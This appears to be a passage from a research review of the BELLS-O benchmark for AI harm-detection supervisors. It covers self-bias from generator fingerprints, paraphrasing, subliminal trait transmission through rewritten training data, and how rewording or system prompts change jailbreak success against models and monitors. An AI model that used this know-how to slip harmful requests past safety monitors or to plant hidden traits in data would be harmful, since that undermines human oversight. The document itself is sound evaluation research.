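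Large general-purpose models can recognise some authors without such training, as the results on single texts show. This makes the third premise more plausible for them than for a small classifier, but it doesn't show that they use this ability when asked about something else. Waibl and colleagues suggest that a supervisor can pick up the generator's fingerprint if the two models represent text internally in similar ways, but they didn't examine the models' internals.

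The fourth premise is needed because familiarity could just as well make a text seem ordinary to the supervisor, in which case self-bias would lower its detection rate. For self-bias to raise the rate, the supervisor has to associate the generator's style with harm, or the familiar wording has to make the harmful intent easier to understand.

The generator wrote all the benign responses in the output set but none of the benign samples in the input set, so comparing the two can help show whether a supervisor treats the generator's style as a warning sign. A supervisor that does this would raise extra false alarms only on the outputs. ministral-3b-2512, the Mistral supervisor, flags 1.7% of the benign inputs and 6.9% of the benign outputs. This difference is consistent with a reaction to the generator's style, but a small model could also be more likely to flag any long response. The same comparison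 for other small models would help to tell these explanations apart.

The fifth premise distinguishes self-bias from the effect of easy prompts. If the generator writes in an obvious way that helps every supervisor equally, detection rates rise but the ranking stays roughly the same.

Even if all five premises hold, the gain has an upper limit. Let *s* be the synthetic share of the harmful prompts, *m* the share of those that the supervisor would miss without the fingerprint, and *q* the share of these misses that the fingerprint turns into detections. The overall detection rate then rises by

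*s* × *m* × *q*.

In the input set, *s* is about 0.35. A supervisor that would miss 10% of the synthetic prompts can gain at most 3.5 percentage points, and only if the fingerprint corrects every miss. In the output set, *s* is 1, so the same supervisor could gain up to 10 points. Good supervisors have little room to improve, but their scores are so close that a small gain can change their ranking.

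### Direct evidence of self-bias

The studies so far identify authors. To find out whether models do better on their own tests, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write benchmarks for mathematics and language understanding and then take one another's tests. A benchmark can be easy for everyone, so they divided each model's score by the average score of the reference models, which were the same seven. They did the same for an established human-made benchmark and took the difference:

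self-bias = (own score / average score) on the model's own benchmark − (own score / average score) on the human benchmark.

A positive self-bias means that a model does better, relative to the others, on its own benchmark than on the human one. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average score on both benchmarks is 70%, a model with the average mathematics self-bias that gets 70% on the human benchmark would get about 77% on the one it wrote itself.

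The formula uses the human benchmark as its baseline, which may not be fair. Some models appeared to do badly on nearly every generated benchmark. Yuan and colleagues traced this to leaked data, because these models had seen the human benchmark in training and their baseline scores were too high. Leaked data can therefore hide self-bias, as well as produce results that look like it.

The paper also tests for three possible causes. The test for style had each model reword the human questions and kept the human answers. The test for subject matter used the model's own questions, but OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered them as a stand-in for people. The test for wrong labels combined human questions with the model's own answers.

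| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Language style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Total self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The causes were measured separately, and their effects add up to slightly more than the total increase in scores. Wrong labels account for most of the increase. A model that makes a mistake when writing the answer key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, and the benchmark counts it as correct. Style, which is closest to what people usually mean by a fingerprint, has the smallest effect in both subjects.

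Xu and colleagues found self-bias in translation, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 source texts per language, had all three models translate them, and graded the results. The main test covered translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Self-bias here is the difference between two ranks:

self-bias = the model's rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other models' benchmarks.

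Rank 1 is best, so a negative value means a model favours itself. Averaged over the four languages, each model ranked first on its own benchmark. Claude's average rank, for example, was 1.12 on its own benchmark and 1.56 and 1.78 on the other two.

In this setup, the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations. A repeat of the test separated the two roles by using an independent translation metric as the grader.

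| Self-bias | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model only writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| The model writes the texts and grades | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Grading accounts for most of Claude's self-bias but only a small part of GPT-4.1's. The first row applies to a benchmark of supervisors, because no model grades the verdicts. The result that each model ranks itself first comes from the second setup and shouldn't be applied to benchmarks like BELLS-O.

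Part of the advantage also came from easier texts, which models produced when they had to write a reference translation along with the source text. When this requirement was removed for Bemba and Aymara, all three models still favoured themselves, though they again did both the writing and the grading. Another part came from repetitive texts, because a model tended to translate its own better than the others did. In those two languages, 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's got stuck in repetition.

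### How far the results carry over to harm detection

Wrong labels, the largest cause in SILENCER, should matter much less in the BELLS-O input set. The generator was instructed to write harmful prompts, rather than labelling them after writing them, and two people then confirmed the labels. Wrong labels are a greater risk in the output set, where people read only a fifth of the harmful pairs. If the generator and a related supervisor both treat the same kind of harmless response as harmful, the benchmark will count the supervisor's error as correct.

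The remaining effects, subject matter and style, together come to about 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. With an average detection rate of 90%, effects of this size would add roughly 4 points or 1 point on the synthetic samples. About a third of the harmful prompts in the input set are synthetic, so the gain over the whole set would be 1.4 or 0.4 points. The full 4 points or 1 point would apply on the output set, where the top five supervisors are within 1.8 points of each other.

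This is only a rough guide to the order of magnitude, and there are good reasons to expect a smaller effect in BELLS-O. Both self-bias studies test the generator itself, whereas the BELLS-O supervisors at most belong to the same model family. Even that doesn't always affect ratings, since judges in *EvalDetectBench* rated transcripts from their own family about the same as others. The translation study also used languages that the models write poorly, which makes their characteristic patterns more pronounced, while BELLS-O is almost entirely in English.

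On the other hand, a supervisor may be more sensitive to style because of its task. A verdict on harm depends partly on the tone and apparent intent that the wording conveys, while a mathematics problem has the same solution however it is worded. Nobody has measured whether this outweighs the reasons for a smaller effect.

An experiment could settle much of this by having generators from several model families write harmful and benign prompts to the same specification, and having supervisors from those families judge all of them. If each supervisor detected more of its own family's harmful prompts than its results on the other prompts would predict, that would be self-bias. If it also flagged more of its own family's benign prompts, the family's style would probably be making it more likely to judge a prompt harmful.

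### The BELLS-O story probe

Waibl and colleagues ran a small exploratory experiment to test whether a harmful context leaves a trace in harmless text. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write about a sensitive topic, such as atomic weapons, and then to write an unrelated story of 50 to 100 words about a boy on a bicycle in the same conversation. They also asked for the story alone in a new conversation. A fresh instance of Sonnet 4.5 then read the two stories side by side and had to say which seemed more threatening.

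They did this for ten scenarios and showed each pair in both orders. Sonnet 4.5 picked the story from the sensitive conversation in every scenario. Guessing at random, once per pair, would produce this result about once in a thousand attempts. Reversing the order rules out a preference for the first or second position, but it doesn't double the number of independent tests, because the two stories stay the same.

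When the first topic was bananas, Sonnet 4.5 chose at chance. The authors conclude that the topic has to be relevant to safety to leave a trace. Other models gave less consistent results:

| Writer | Reader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Correct in all ten scenarios |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Correct |
| Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Not reliable |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Weaker than with Sonnet 4.5 |

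Qwen and Mistral Medium also responded in single trials. Replication across model families was fragile and depended on the providers' default settings.

The experiment suggests that an earlier topic can influence a later, harmless-looking text enough to change a model's judgement of it. This gives some support to the fourth premise, since the influence made the story seem more threatening. The BELLS-O generator wrote each harmful prompt in a context full of others, so its prompts could carry a similar trace. But those prompts are openly harmful, so a faint trace would add little to what a supervisor can already read.

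The experiment doesn't show that a model can recognise a generator. The same model wrote both stories in each pair, so its fingerprint was in both and couldn't have determined the choice. Haiku also did better with Sonnet's stories than with its own, which fits poorly with the idea that models recognise their own style.

There may also be a simpler explanation than a hidden trace. An earlier conversation about weapons might make a story slightly more tense than one about bananas would, and any attentive reader could notice the difference. In the published example, the boy in the story from the weapons conversation races through city streets and dodges tourists, while the boy in the other story rides through a meadow and coasts down to his village. Neither story is threatening, but someone forced to choose could reasonably pick the first. Having people and unrelated models judge the same pairs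 would test this explanation.

### Why asking the model doesn't help

Waibl and colleagues asked a supervisor, Sonnet 4.5, what it had reacted to. Its answer cited phrases in the chosen story that the researchers thought fit perfectly well in a harmless story about cycling.

They then tested how stable such explanations are. Sonnet 4.5 read two stories written in different contexts and said which it thought was evaluating it. The researchers started seven follow-up conversations from that answer. Some accepted the choice and asked for reasons, some suggested that the clue lay in how the model had generated the story, and others disputed the choice or proposed a different scenario. The model gave a confident explanation each time, but the explanations didn't agree. They followed the wording of the question, and when a question disputed the choice, the model justified the opposite one. When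 later shown all seven explanations and asked to pick the most honest, it picked the one that expressed uncertainty.

This evidence comes from one model and one decision, but Desai and colleagues found a similar gap between the reasons a model gives and the causes of its decisions in a much larger study. In 9.5% of its explanations for texts written entirely by people, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. Desai and colleagues then changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that contained dates. At most four of the model's verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

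In that study, different models' explanations largely cited the same evidence, and asking for explanations made some verdicts more accurate. Explanations can therefore suggest which features of a text are worth testing. But finding out whether a feature affects the verdict requires changing the feature and checking whether the verdict changes.

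## What paraphrasing removes, what it leaves and what it adds

Researchers can test whether a supervisor reacts to a generator's wording by rewording the prompts and changing nothing else. A faithful paraphrase keeps the request, its severity and its category of harm, but may change the vocabulary, sentence structure and spelling. If the rewording changes the request, severity or category, the result is a new test item and its old label may be wrong. The table shows some versions of the prompt "How can I forge a doctor's note?"

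| New version | What changed | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| "What's a good way to fake a sick note?" | Only the wording | Yes |
| "How can I tell if a doctor's note is forged?" | The request, which is now harmless | No |
| "How can I forge doctor's notes and sell them to hundreds of people?" | The severity | No |
| "How can I read a colleague's medical file?" | The category, which is now privacy | No |

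Tone is a borderline case, because it can affect how serious a request seems. SafetyFlow rewords prompts to make its benchmark more varied, and Zhu and colleagues give the rewording model a random role, such as teacher or gambler, and a random tone, such as angry or sarcastic. A question about a neighbour may then read as a threat in one tone and a joke in another. There is less reason to take that risk in BELLS-O, which rewords its prompts to hide the habits of the model that wrote them.

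### The two BELLS-O paraphrasers

Waibl and colleagues trained their own paraphraser for the 380 synthetic input prompts. They started with about 7,000 prompts written by people, mostly from existing conversation datasets. Dolphin Mistral, the benchmark's generator, then rewrote each one in three ways: more simply, more formally and with a different sentence structure. This produced up to 21,000 pairs, each with a human prompt and a machine version. They used these pairs to train the paraphraser to turn the machine version into something closer to the human one.

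They kept only pairs with an embedding similarity between 0.65 and 0.95. Pairs above 0.95 are nearly identical, and training on them would teach the paraphraser to copy its input. Below 0.65, the machine version probably no longer matches what the person asked.

Training the paraphraser on human prompts gives it real examples to imitate, which is better than telling a chat model to sound human. But in the training pairs, Dolphin Mistral only reworded people's ideas, while for the benchmark it also came up with the ideas. The paraphraser may not have learned to remove patterns that appear only when Dolphin Mistral invents a request.

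Two settings also affect the result. The first cuts each reworded prompt after its first sentence, which keeps it short but can remove context. The second is a strong penalty on repeated words, which the software also applies to words from the original prompt. This pushes the paraphraser towards new vocabulary, which probably helps to hide the generator but makes a change of meaning more likely.

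The output set needed a different method because there was no collection of human-written harmful responses to train on. Instead, an existing model, Dolphin 2.2 70B, was told to rewrite each response at the sentence level and preserve its intent. A larger model was chosen because a long text has more meaning to lose. Sentence-level rewriting is safer than freely rewriting the whole text, but it tends to keep the order of the points and the amount of detail, which can also be habits of the generator.

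Neither paraphraser is one of the supervisors tested in the benchmark. If a supervisor had reworded the prompts, it might have replaced the generator's fingerprint with its own and gained an advantage.

### What four AI-text detectors found

The authors tested four commercial AI-text detectors on five human-written samples, five raw samples from the generator and five reworded ones. All four rated the raw samples 95–100% likely to be machine-written. Three rated both the reworded and the human samples 0–20%. The fourth, Undetectable AI, rated both groups about 30–70%.

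Fifteen samples are enough to show that the rewording changed something. On each detector, all five raw samples scored higher than all five reworded ones. If rewording made no difference, the chance of this happening on any one detector would be 1 in 252.

However, the test can't show that the reworded prompts look as human as the human-written ones. Even if a detector passes all five reworded samples, it might still flag up to about 45% of such prompts, since a detector with that flag rate would pass all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Using four detectors helps little if they all judged the same few texts.

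The detectors also detect a generic machine style, and a prompt can lose that style while keeping word choices that are more typical of Mistral than of Qwen. Some published examples of the reworded prompts have a lowercase "i" for "I", missing articles and other slips. People make such mistakes much more often than chat models do, so the slips alone may lower a detector's score. The authors say that the test mainly confirms the change of style, and that none of their checks can distinguish a removed fingerprint from a weakened one.

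### What survives rewriting

Sun and colleagues tested directly whether rewriting hides the source of a text. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase answers from several groups of models, translate them into Chinese or summarise them in one paragraph. They trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Text | 5 large chat models | 4 smaller chat models | 4 base models |
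|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarised | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Paraphrasing removed more of the fingerprint from texts by base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, than from texts by chat models. But the base models' paraphrased texts could still be identified far more accurately than by guessing.

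The translations contain almost none of the original words, but a classifier can still use what an answer covers, in what order and in how much detail. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice in identifying the source. They may be overstating this. GPT-4o mini may have kept lists, headings and bold type, and a classifier had already identified the source of most of the large chat models' answers from formatting alone. Accuracy fell sharply for single-paragraph summaries, which would have lost most of that formatting along with much of the content.

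These results apply better to the BELLS-O output set than to its input prompts, since a one-sentence request has no headings and hardly any order. Modarres and colleagues got much lower accuracy on short, reworded excerpts without formatting. The BELLS-O input paraphraser might also remove more than GPT-4o mini did, because it was trained to undo the style of one particular model.

### Why the topics stay the same

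Even a perfect paraphraser can't remove the generator's choice of topic, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the request. If one generator writes 30 of its 100 fraud prompts about fake charities and another writes 10, rewording the prompts won't change those numbers.

The content of the prompts limits how well paraphrasing can hide a fingerprint. Suppose someone reduces each prompt to a plain note of what it asks, and a classifier given only these notes identifies which of two generators wrote the prompt 60% of the time. No paraphrase that preserves what the prompts ask for could bring the best possible classifier below 60%, because that classifier could reduce the paraphrase to the same note.

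Topic may matter as much as style. In Yuan and colleagues' self-bias experiments, topic had a slightly larger effect than language style in both mathematics and language understanding, though both effects were small. A supervisor could have a similar advantage if the generator tends to write about the kinds of fraud or harassment that their shared training data covers well.

Benchmark makers can weaken a topic fingerprint by mixing prompts from several unrelated generators, or by having people write the list of scenarios. BELLS-O partly does this by starting from its authors' own seed prompts, but the generator still chose the new scenarios.

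### The paraphraser's own traces

A paraphraser is also a language model, so it may leave its own fingerprint. Some of the strongest evidence comes from research on "subliminal learning", in which a model trained on another model's text picks up traits that the text never mentions. In one experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a model learned to prefer owls from number sequences written by a model with that preference.

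Gisler, He and Qiu (*You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, 2026) tested whether a paraphrase can transmit a preference in the same way. They told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal and had it repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. After filtering out unfaithful paraphrases and any that mentioned the animal, they trained a second copy on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. They trained a control copy on paraphrases by GPT-4.1 nano when it had not been told that it loved the animal.

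The copy trained on the dolphin lover's paraphrases named dolphins as its favourite 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves, and the result for owls wasn't statistically significant. Even paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. The wording of a paraphrase can therefore carry information about the paraphraser that checking its meaning doesn't reveal.

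Other experiments support the general result. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced it with Llama 3.1 8B and a preference for tigers, and traced the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activations. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transmission in eight new kinds of training task, though with summaries a preference for whales was passed on almost every time and one for giraffes never was.

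Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a trait from an earlier model, planted in training data, can also survive after a different model paraphrases every sample.

These studies are only indirect evidence about benchmarks. Their student models were trained on thousands of examples, ten times over in the study by Gisler and colleagues, whereas a supervisor reads each test prompt once and isn't trained on it. A preference for dolphins is also very different from a tendency to call a text harmful. But the studies do show that a paraphrase can look faithful and still carry traces of its source. Keeping the paraphraser unrelated to the supervisors is therefore sensible, especially since Gisler and colleagues used the same model as writer and learner and didn't test other combinations.

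Finding a paraphraser from a different model family than every supervisor is hard. The input paraphraser in BELLS-O descends from Meta's LLaMA 1 and the output paraphraser from Llama 2, while the benchmark includes supervisors based on Llama 3 and 4. Waibl and colleagues argue that the older models' style shouldn't favour supervisors based on the newer ones. That's reasonable, but Ko and colleagues found that some of a family's fingerprint carries over between versions.

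In the published scores, the two supervisors with Llama in their names, Llama Guard 4 and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron guard, detect 4.9 and 4.0 percentage points more of the synthetic prompts than of the other harmful prompts. The median difference for all 24 supervisors is 2.8 points. Each difference has a margin of error of about 3 to 6 points, so these two might have a small advantage or none.

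A model's training data can also link it to another developer. The input paraphraser is built on Wizard-Vicuna, whose developers fine-tuned it on conversations written by ChatGPT, and Sun and colleagues found that such training passes on a model's style. The same comparison gives no consistent sign that this favours OpenAI's supervisors, as the differences for six OpenAI systems range from −15.0 to +9.9 points. The later training on human prompts probably also covered up much of the ChatGPT style.

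The paraphraser's style, like the generator's, appears only in the harmful prompts of the input set. If a developer later trains a supervisor on the published prompts, the supervisor could learn to treat the paraphraser's odd grammar as a sign of harm.

### Jailbreak text that nobody reworded

The synthetic base prompts in the jailbreak set had gone through the paraphraser. But language models then added text around many of them, and this text didn't go through a paraphraser.

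How much new text a model writes depends on the technique. DeepSeek V3.2 translated requests into rare languages, so it chose every word of the result. No DeepSeek model is among the supervisors, so self-bias is unlikely for these translations. In another technique, Dolphin Mistral only picked out the sensitive words in a request, and a script altered them, so the model added little or no wording.

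Other samples hide the request among harmless questions and answers on topics such as cooking or gardening. The authors produced this filler with the pipeline they had built for the content-moderation prompts, which uses Dolphin Mistral as its generator. If they did not reword the filler, a sample could contain one reworded sentence and several paragraphs in the generator's original style.

The benign jailbreak samples use the same techniques, which should limit how much a supervisor can gain from detecting a wrapper's style. A supervisor that treats that style as a warning sign will also flag more of the benign samples, so its false-positive rate will rise along with its detection rate.

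For the psychological techniques, a model writes a scenario and then combines it with the request, which can change the request. In the published example, the base prompt only hints at self-harm, while the finished sample asks about it in blunt, technical terms. The label is still correct, but a supervisor that missed the base prompt might detect this version because it is more explicit. Its result is then weaker evidence of how well it handles the jailbreak technique.

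### Changes in meaning and severity

The appendix to the June version of BELLS-O shows one prompt from each of the eleven categories before and after rewording. The table describes four of the milder pairs.

| Category | Before | After | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | Asks how to set up a shell company to "hide my true income sources" | Asks for an offshore company "for money laundering purposes" | More explicit |
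| Harmful manipulation | Asks for "psychological tactics" to make someone feel unappreciated | Asks how to "manipulate people" into feeling inadequate | More explicit |
| Academic and professional dishonesty | Asks how to "harass a neighbor" by tampering with mail | Asks for ideas to "bother" a neighbour's deliveries | Milder |
| Privacy | Asks how to see someone's browser history "without their knowledge" | Asks how to get into browsing data "secretly" | About the same |

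In the first pair, the meaning changes as well as the wording. People hide income for various reasons, such as evading tax or keeping money from a spouse, while money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime. Both requests are harmful, so the label doesn't change. But the new version names a crime, which should make the request easier for a supervisor to recognise.

The reworded manipulation prompt has a similar problem, since it contains the word "manipulate", which is close to the name of its category. The "harmful" label is less certain for the reworded mail prompt, because tampering with mail is a crime in many countries but bothering someone's deliveries could be a prank. Neither wording of the mail prompt fits well in a category about dishonesty, and paraphrasing can't correct that. The November version of the paper prints a different example for this category.

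In about four of the eleven pairs, the paraphrase is more explicit than the original. In two it is milder, and in five it is roughly the same. In one of the milder pairs, which concerns self-harm, the original states the plan openly and the paraphrase uses a euphemism. Eleven examples chosen for the paper are too few to show that paraphrasing usually makes the harm more explicit, but they do show that it can change severity in either direction.

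In the output set, the paraphraser removed hedges. Waibl and colleagues say in the June version that the exact meaning of a response sometimes shifted, but that the harm stayed the same or increased. A response without warnings is probably easier for a supervisor to judge, although this doesn't make the labels wrong. The appendix prints only the raw responses, so readers need access to the restricted dataset to see how much the paraphraser changed.

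Hedging also shows that style and meaning can't always be separated. A model's habit of adding warnings is part of its fingerprint, but the warnings also affect how harmful a response is. A paraphraser that removes them to help hide the generator therefore changes the response's severity.

A good check would be to show people the old and new versions of each prompt in random order and ask which is more serious, or whether they are equally serious. One person could do this for all 380 input prompts in a few hours. The long responses would take longer, but a random sample of them would be enough to detect a general trend.

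### What a similarity threshold can miss

Automatic checks are cheaper, and many of them measure how similar the embeddings of two texts are. For embeddings *u* and *v*, the usual measure is

cosine similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they have little in common. Embeddings represent the subject of a text well, but they can be much less sensitive to who does what to whom. "How do I stop someone from tracking my phone?" and "How do I track someone's phone without being stopped?" share a subject and most of their words, so they may get a high score even though only the first is harmless. A faithful rewrite in slang may get a low score because the embedding model represents the slang poorly.

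Small changes in long texts are even easier to miss. Suppose a paraphraser leaves 19 of a response's 20 sentences unchanged but deletes the one containing a warning. If a text's embedding were the average of its sentence embeddings, and those were unrelated and of equal length, the similarity between the original and the paraphrase would be √(19/20), or about 0.97. The limits used for the BELLS-O training pairs would count that as a near-copy. Sentences in a real response are related, which would usually push the score higher.

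Choosing a threshold also takes judgement. BELLS-O accepted a pair with a similarity of 0.70 as a faithful rewrite, while Zhu and colleagues would have treated that pair as two different prompts, since they counted only pairs above 0.75 as duplicates. The two teams used different embedding models, so their scores may not be comparable. Benchmark makers therefore need to check a threshold by reading pairs just above and just below it, instead of simply copying one from another paper.

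BELLS-O applied the limits to the pairs used to train the paraphraser. They affected what it learned but don't guarantee that every prompt it later wrote is faithful.

A language model can check more specific properties. Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate how faithful each paraphrase was and kept only those that scored above 0.95. They then had GPT-5-mini recheck samples of these and, for sentences that insulted an animal, told it to look for softened or reversed opinions. It rejected only 1–2% of the paraphrases it checked. They read the rejected ones and found nine that had softened or reversed the opinion. A similar check for BELLS-O could test whether the new version adds a crime, removes a warning or changes the purpose.

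But a model that checks meaning can itself miss changes in meaning, and Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't have people validate the ratings. The preference for dolphins also got through both checks. A paraphrase can therefore pass a strict test of meaning and still carry a fingerprint, so a benchmark needs to check for meaning and fingerprints separately.

### How much wording changes safety scores

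Rewording can change a safety score a great deal. When Golchin and Wetter removed openly incriminating language from AdvBench, the average attack success rate rose from 3.86% to 87.54%, an even larger effect than on HarmBench. An ordinary paraphrase should have a much smaller effect.

The text around a request can also affect whether a jailbreak succeeds. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the jailbreak prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The study tested three attacks on seven open models, using five system prompts, each giving the model a different personality. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than it was by default. The success rate of one attack on Llama 2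 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while that of another on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%.

Without a jailbreak, however, the harmful requests never succeeded under any of these system prompts. This suggests that wording matters most when a model is close to changing its decision. If every supervisor catches a blunt prompt, they will probably also catch many different paraphrases of it, but a single word may determine whether they catch a subtle prompt.

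Those two studies measured refusals, but Waibl and colleagues found a comparable result for supervisors. They gave four general-purpose models the same 1,400 input prompts and varied only the verdict instruction. Under the short instruction, the models judged whether the prompt was harmful. Under the longer one, they judged whether answering would violate typical usage policies. The third version added the benchmark's categories. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

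| Supervisor | Short instruction | Longer instruction | With categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5 | 91.8 | 93.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5 | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9 | 86.1 | 89.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained ten points from either longer instruction, while GPT-5.2 lost almost eight from the longer instruction without categories. The top-scoring model also changed, from gpt-oss-120b to Mistral Large 3. The instructions differ in content as well as wording, so a faithful paraphrase would probably change the scores less. But the test prompts were identical throughout, so the way the generator or the paraphraser wrote them did not cause these differences.

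A benchmark maker can measure the effect of wording by having several unrelated models reword the same prompts and scoring every supervisor on each version. If a supervisor's detection rate is 93% on one version and 88% on another, a two-point lead over another supervisor on a single version is weak evidence that it is better. People would still have to check that the versions ask for the same thing, or a change in meaning could be mistaken for an effect of wording.

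## Whether a score shift can show that the fingerprint is gone

The original evidence that paraphrasing worked in BELLS-O is a change in one supervisor's score. In the first evaluation run, ministral-3b-2512 detected about 97% of the harmful input prompts and led by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues found this suspicious, because the model had done less well on other benchmarks and another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After they reworded those prompts, its score fell to about 94%. Their argument has five steps:

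1. The model's first score was higher than its ability could explain.
2. Between the two runs, only the wording of the 380 synthetic prompts changed.
3. The model's score fell by three points.
4. No other supervisor's score moved materially, so the new wording wasn't simply harder.
5. The old wording therefore favoured the Mistral model, and paraphrasing took that advantage away.

The June version of the paper calls this removal of the fingerprint, and the November version calls it suppression.

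### Why one score should fall and the others shouldn't

A paraphrase is supposed to leave unchanged what a benchmark measures, so it may seem odd to count a changed score as a success. But a biased score has two parts:

score = ability to detect these requests + advantage from the generator's style.

Good paraphrasing removes the advantage a supervisor gets from the generator's fingerprint without changing the rest of its score. Suppose a Mistral supervisor detects 95% of the prompts but would detect only 92% without that advantage, while an unrelated supervisor detects 93%. Perfect paraphrasing should lower the Mistral supervisor's score to 92% and leave the other at 93%. If both scores fall by three points instead, the new wording is probably harder. If neither score changes, either there was no advantage or the paraphraser didn't remove it.

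Researchers can't tell from the size of the fall how much of the advantage is left. If the advantage was five points, a three-point fall leaves two. If it was one point, the model lost the other two points for some other reason. To tell these cases apart, researchers need an estimate of what the model would score without the advantage.

### What three points mean on 380 prompts

A three-point drop on 1,100 harmful prompts means 33 more misses. If all of them were among the 380 reworded prompts, the model's detection rate on those prompts fell by 8.7 points. Random variation in the model's answers can't explain such a large change, because in five later runs on identical prompts, the 95% margin for its average detection rate was only 0.1 points.

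The same arithmetic makes the other supervisors' stability less impressive. A supervisor whose overall score falls by one point may have lost 2.9 points on the reworded prompts, yet many readers wouldn't call a one-point change material. The paper doesn't define "material" or include the scores from the first run.

Both scores are also rounded. If 97% means 96.5% to 97.5% and 94% means 93.5% to 94.5%, the number of detected prompts fell by between 23 and 43. What the scores cover is also slightly unclear, because the paper describes them as detection "on the full evaluation set". If they are the share of correct verdicts on all 1,400 prompts, including benign ones, a three-point drop is 42 prompts, or a drop of 11.1 points on the reworded ones.

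### A conflict with the later results

When the model scored 97%, it missed 33 harmful prompts. It therefore detected at least 687 of the 720 prompts that nobody reworded, or 95.4%, even if all 33 misses were among them. If its verdicts on these 720 stayed the same after the other 380 were paraphrased, all 33 new misses were among the reworded prompts, so it detected at most 347 of the 380, or 91.3%. In that case, the synthetic prompts were harder for this model than the rest after paraphrasing.

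The November results show the opposite.

| ministral-3b-2512 | Reworded synthetic prompts | Other harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the fall from 97% to 94% | At most 91.3% | At least 95.4% |
| The same, allowing for rounding | At most 93.9% | At least 94.7% |
| Measured in November | 96.1% | 91.2% |

The November figures also limit how much a fingerprint could have raised the score. If the model detects 91.2% of the other 720 prompts, detecting all 380 synthetic prompts would give it an overall score of only about 94%. It now misses about 15 synthetic prompts, so the original wording could have added at most 1.4 points under the November conditions. A fingerprint in the synthetic prompts can't account for a score of 97% unless the model also did much better on the prompts that stayed the same.

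The November version says that the fall from 97% to 94% comes from an earlier evaluation setup, so the two sets of results needn't match exactly. The settings could have changed after the June version, but then the model must have lost at least 30 detections among the unchanged prompts and gained at least 18 among the reworded ones, although its overall rate only went from 93.5% in June to 92.9% in November. It seems likelier that its verdicts on the unchanged prompts had already changed when its score fell to 94%. In that case, paraphrasing caused only part of the fall, or perhaps none of it. The verdicts from the first run would show whether this happened, but they haven't been published.

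### Other explanations for the fall

Changes in software or in a provider's service can move a score by three points without any paraphrasing. Waibl and colleagues compared their November results on the input set with single runs from about six months earlier. Of the 22 supervisors with both results, 17 stayed within two points and the other five moved by at least three.

| Supervisor | Change in detection (points) | Explanation in the paper |
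|---|---|---|
| ThinkGuard | +9.0 | The software that reads the replies, and other settings |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.9 | The software that reads the replies, and other settings |
| GPT-5 nano | −3.0 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.3 | Unknown |
| ShieldGemma 2B | −6.5 | An explicit temperature setting of 0 |

According to the paper, fixing a model's version doesn't fix the system a provider runs it on. The first run and the one after paraphrasing were probably closer together in time than these, so the system is less likely to have changed between them, but it could have.

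Harder wording could also explain the shift, because a small general-purpose model may handle the paraphraser's broken grammar less well than a large model or a specialised guardrail. The other supervisors' stable scores are evidence against this only if at least some of them are as sensitive to wording as ministral-3b-2512. Changes in severity could also shift one supervisor's score and not the others', since their effects may cancel out for most supervisors but not for one that is close to judging the milder paraphrases harmless.

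The other scores stayed stable, which is also a problem for the fingerprint explanation. BELLS-O includes three more supervisors from the Mistral family (Mistral Large 3, WildGuard and PolyGuard-Ministral). If the prompts favoured the whole family, those scores should have fallen too. The paper doesn't list the supervisors in the first run, so some of the three may have been missing. If they took part, the advantage was either specific to the smallest model or not a family fingerprint.

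Finally, Waibl and colleagues looked into this model because its score was unusually high. Scores chosen for that reason tend to fall when measured again, because luck often contributes to them. Here, the luck would be that the original wording happened to suit the model. Suppose 30 equally good supervisors each have a 91% chance of detecting any one version of a synthetic prompt. By luck alone, the best scorer will detect about 11 more of the 380 than its ability would predict, and on average it will lose those 11 when the wording changes. That is one point on the full set. In practice, a supervisor usually gives the same verdict on two versions of a request, so such luck probably explains less than a point.

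### How to show that a score hasn't changed

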